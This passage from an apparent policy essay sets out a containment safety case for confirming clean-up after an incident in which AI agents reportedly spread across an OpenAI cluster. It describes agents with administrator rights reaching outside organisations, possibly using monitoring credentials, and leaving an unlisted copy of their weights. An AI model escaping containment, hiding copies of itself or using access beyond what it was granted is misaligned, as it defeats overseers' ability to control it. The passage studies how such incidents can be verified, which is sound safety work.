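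These orders are a useful model for deciding what a clean-up should cover, because they include derivatives and copies held by third parties. They are less helpful on how to prove that the clean-up is complete. Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The threat of prosecution discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. OpenAI's teams could have sworn in good faith to their July 23 report of a complete shutdown, and the report would still have missed a checkpoint.

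### A containment safety case

The safety case is a better model than the certificate. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator examines the operator's reasoning and asks for more where the evidence is thin, without having to inspect every valve.

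Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was only about a year old. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who compiled the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. In an AI clean-up, operators who believe that the weights were on separate machines could easily make the same mistake.

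In a containment safety case, an operator could claim that the chance of anything remaining is below a stated figure and support this with narrower claims. The last column shows the questions OpenAI would still have to answer, based on its public account of July.

| Claim | Evidence | What OpenAI would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows what the agents reached | A timeline built from logs the agents could not alter | Which logs were out of reach of agents with administrator rights over the cluster? |
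| Its own systems hold no unlisted copy of the weights | An inventory checked against storage, plus a search for altered copies | How did it find the checkpoint of July 29, and would that method find one that nobody was using? |
| No copy of the weights left | Records of who read the weights and their keys, and traffic totals for the whole period | Did anyone check either? |
| Nothing unapproved is running | Chip use matched to jobs, and model queries matched to accounts | How did it check without a company-wide tool for finding test workloads? |
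| Exposed credentials no longer work | A dated list of replacements, and failed attempts to use the old ones | How many of the 956 secrets has it replaced? |
| Other organisations have looked | Written replies stating what each one searched and how far back its logs go | What did the outside services search? |
| Someone would notice whatever the search missed | Tests of the monitoring, and a named person in charge of it | Did agents use the monitoring tool's credentials before OpenAI replaced them? |

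For each search, the operator should give a measured detection probability or say that it hasn't measured one. It should also show which claims rest on the same records, since a fault in one logging system could undermine several claims at once.

Some gaps will be permanent. If the traffic logs for May have expired, the operator can't recover them, and it should say so instead of letting the reader assume the check covered May. It can then explain how it is making up for the gap, such as by replacing every key in use at the time or watching outside services for the model's distinctive answers. A reviewer may accept that or decide that the model's successors should stay off the network for longer.

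The reviewer needs more freedom than METR and Redwood Research had. At a minimum, they should set the dates, choose which systems to sample, hide test items for the search to find, and speak directly to the outside organisations the agents reached. The operator will have legitimate secrets, such as where it stores its weights and which flaws it hasn't yet fixed. It could show those to the reviewer in confidence and publish a version that includes every claim and gap but fewer technical details. If the two disagree about a redaction, the reviewer should be free to say so publicly.

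They should also agree on these terms before an incident. OpenAI and METR settled theirs on July 29, 2026, nine days after OpenAI started rebuilding the affected cluster. An investigator looking for remaining copies or hidden instances would have wanted to be there before the rebuild, to make sure that someone copied the disks.
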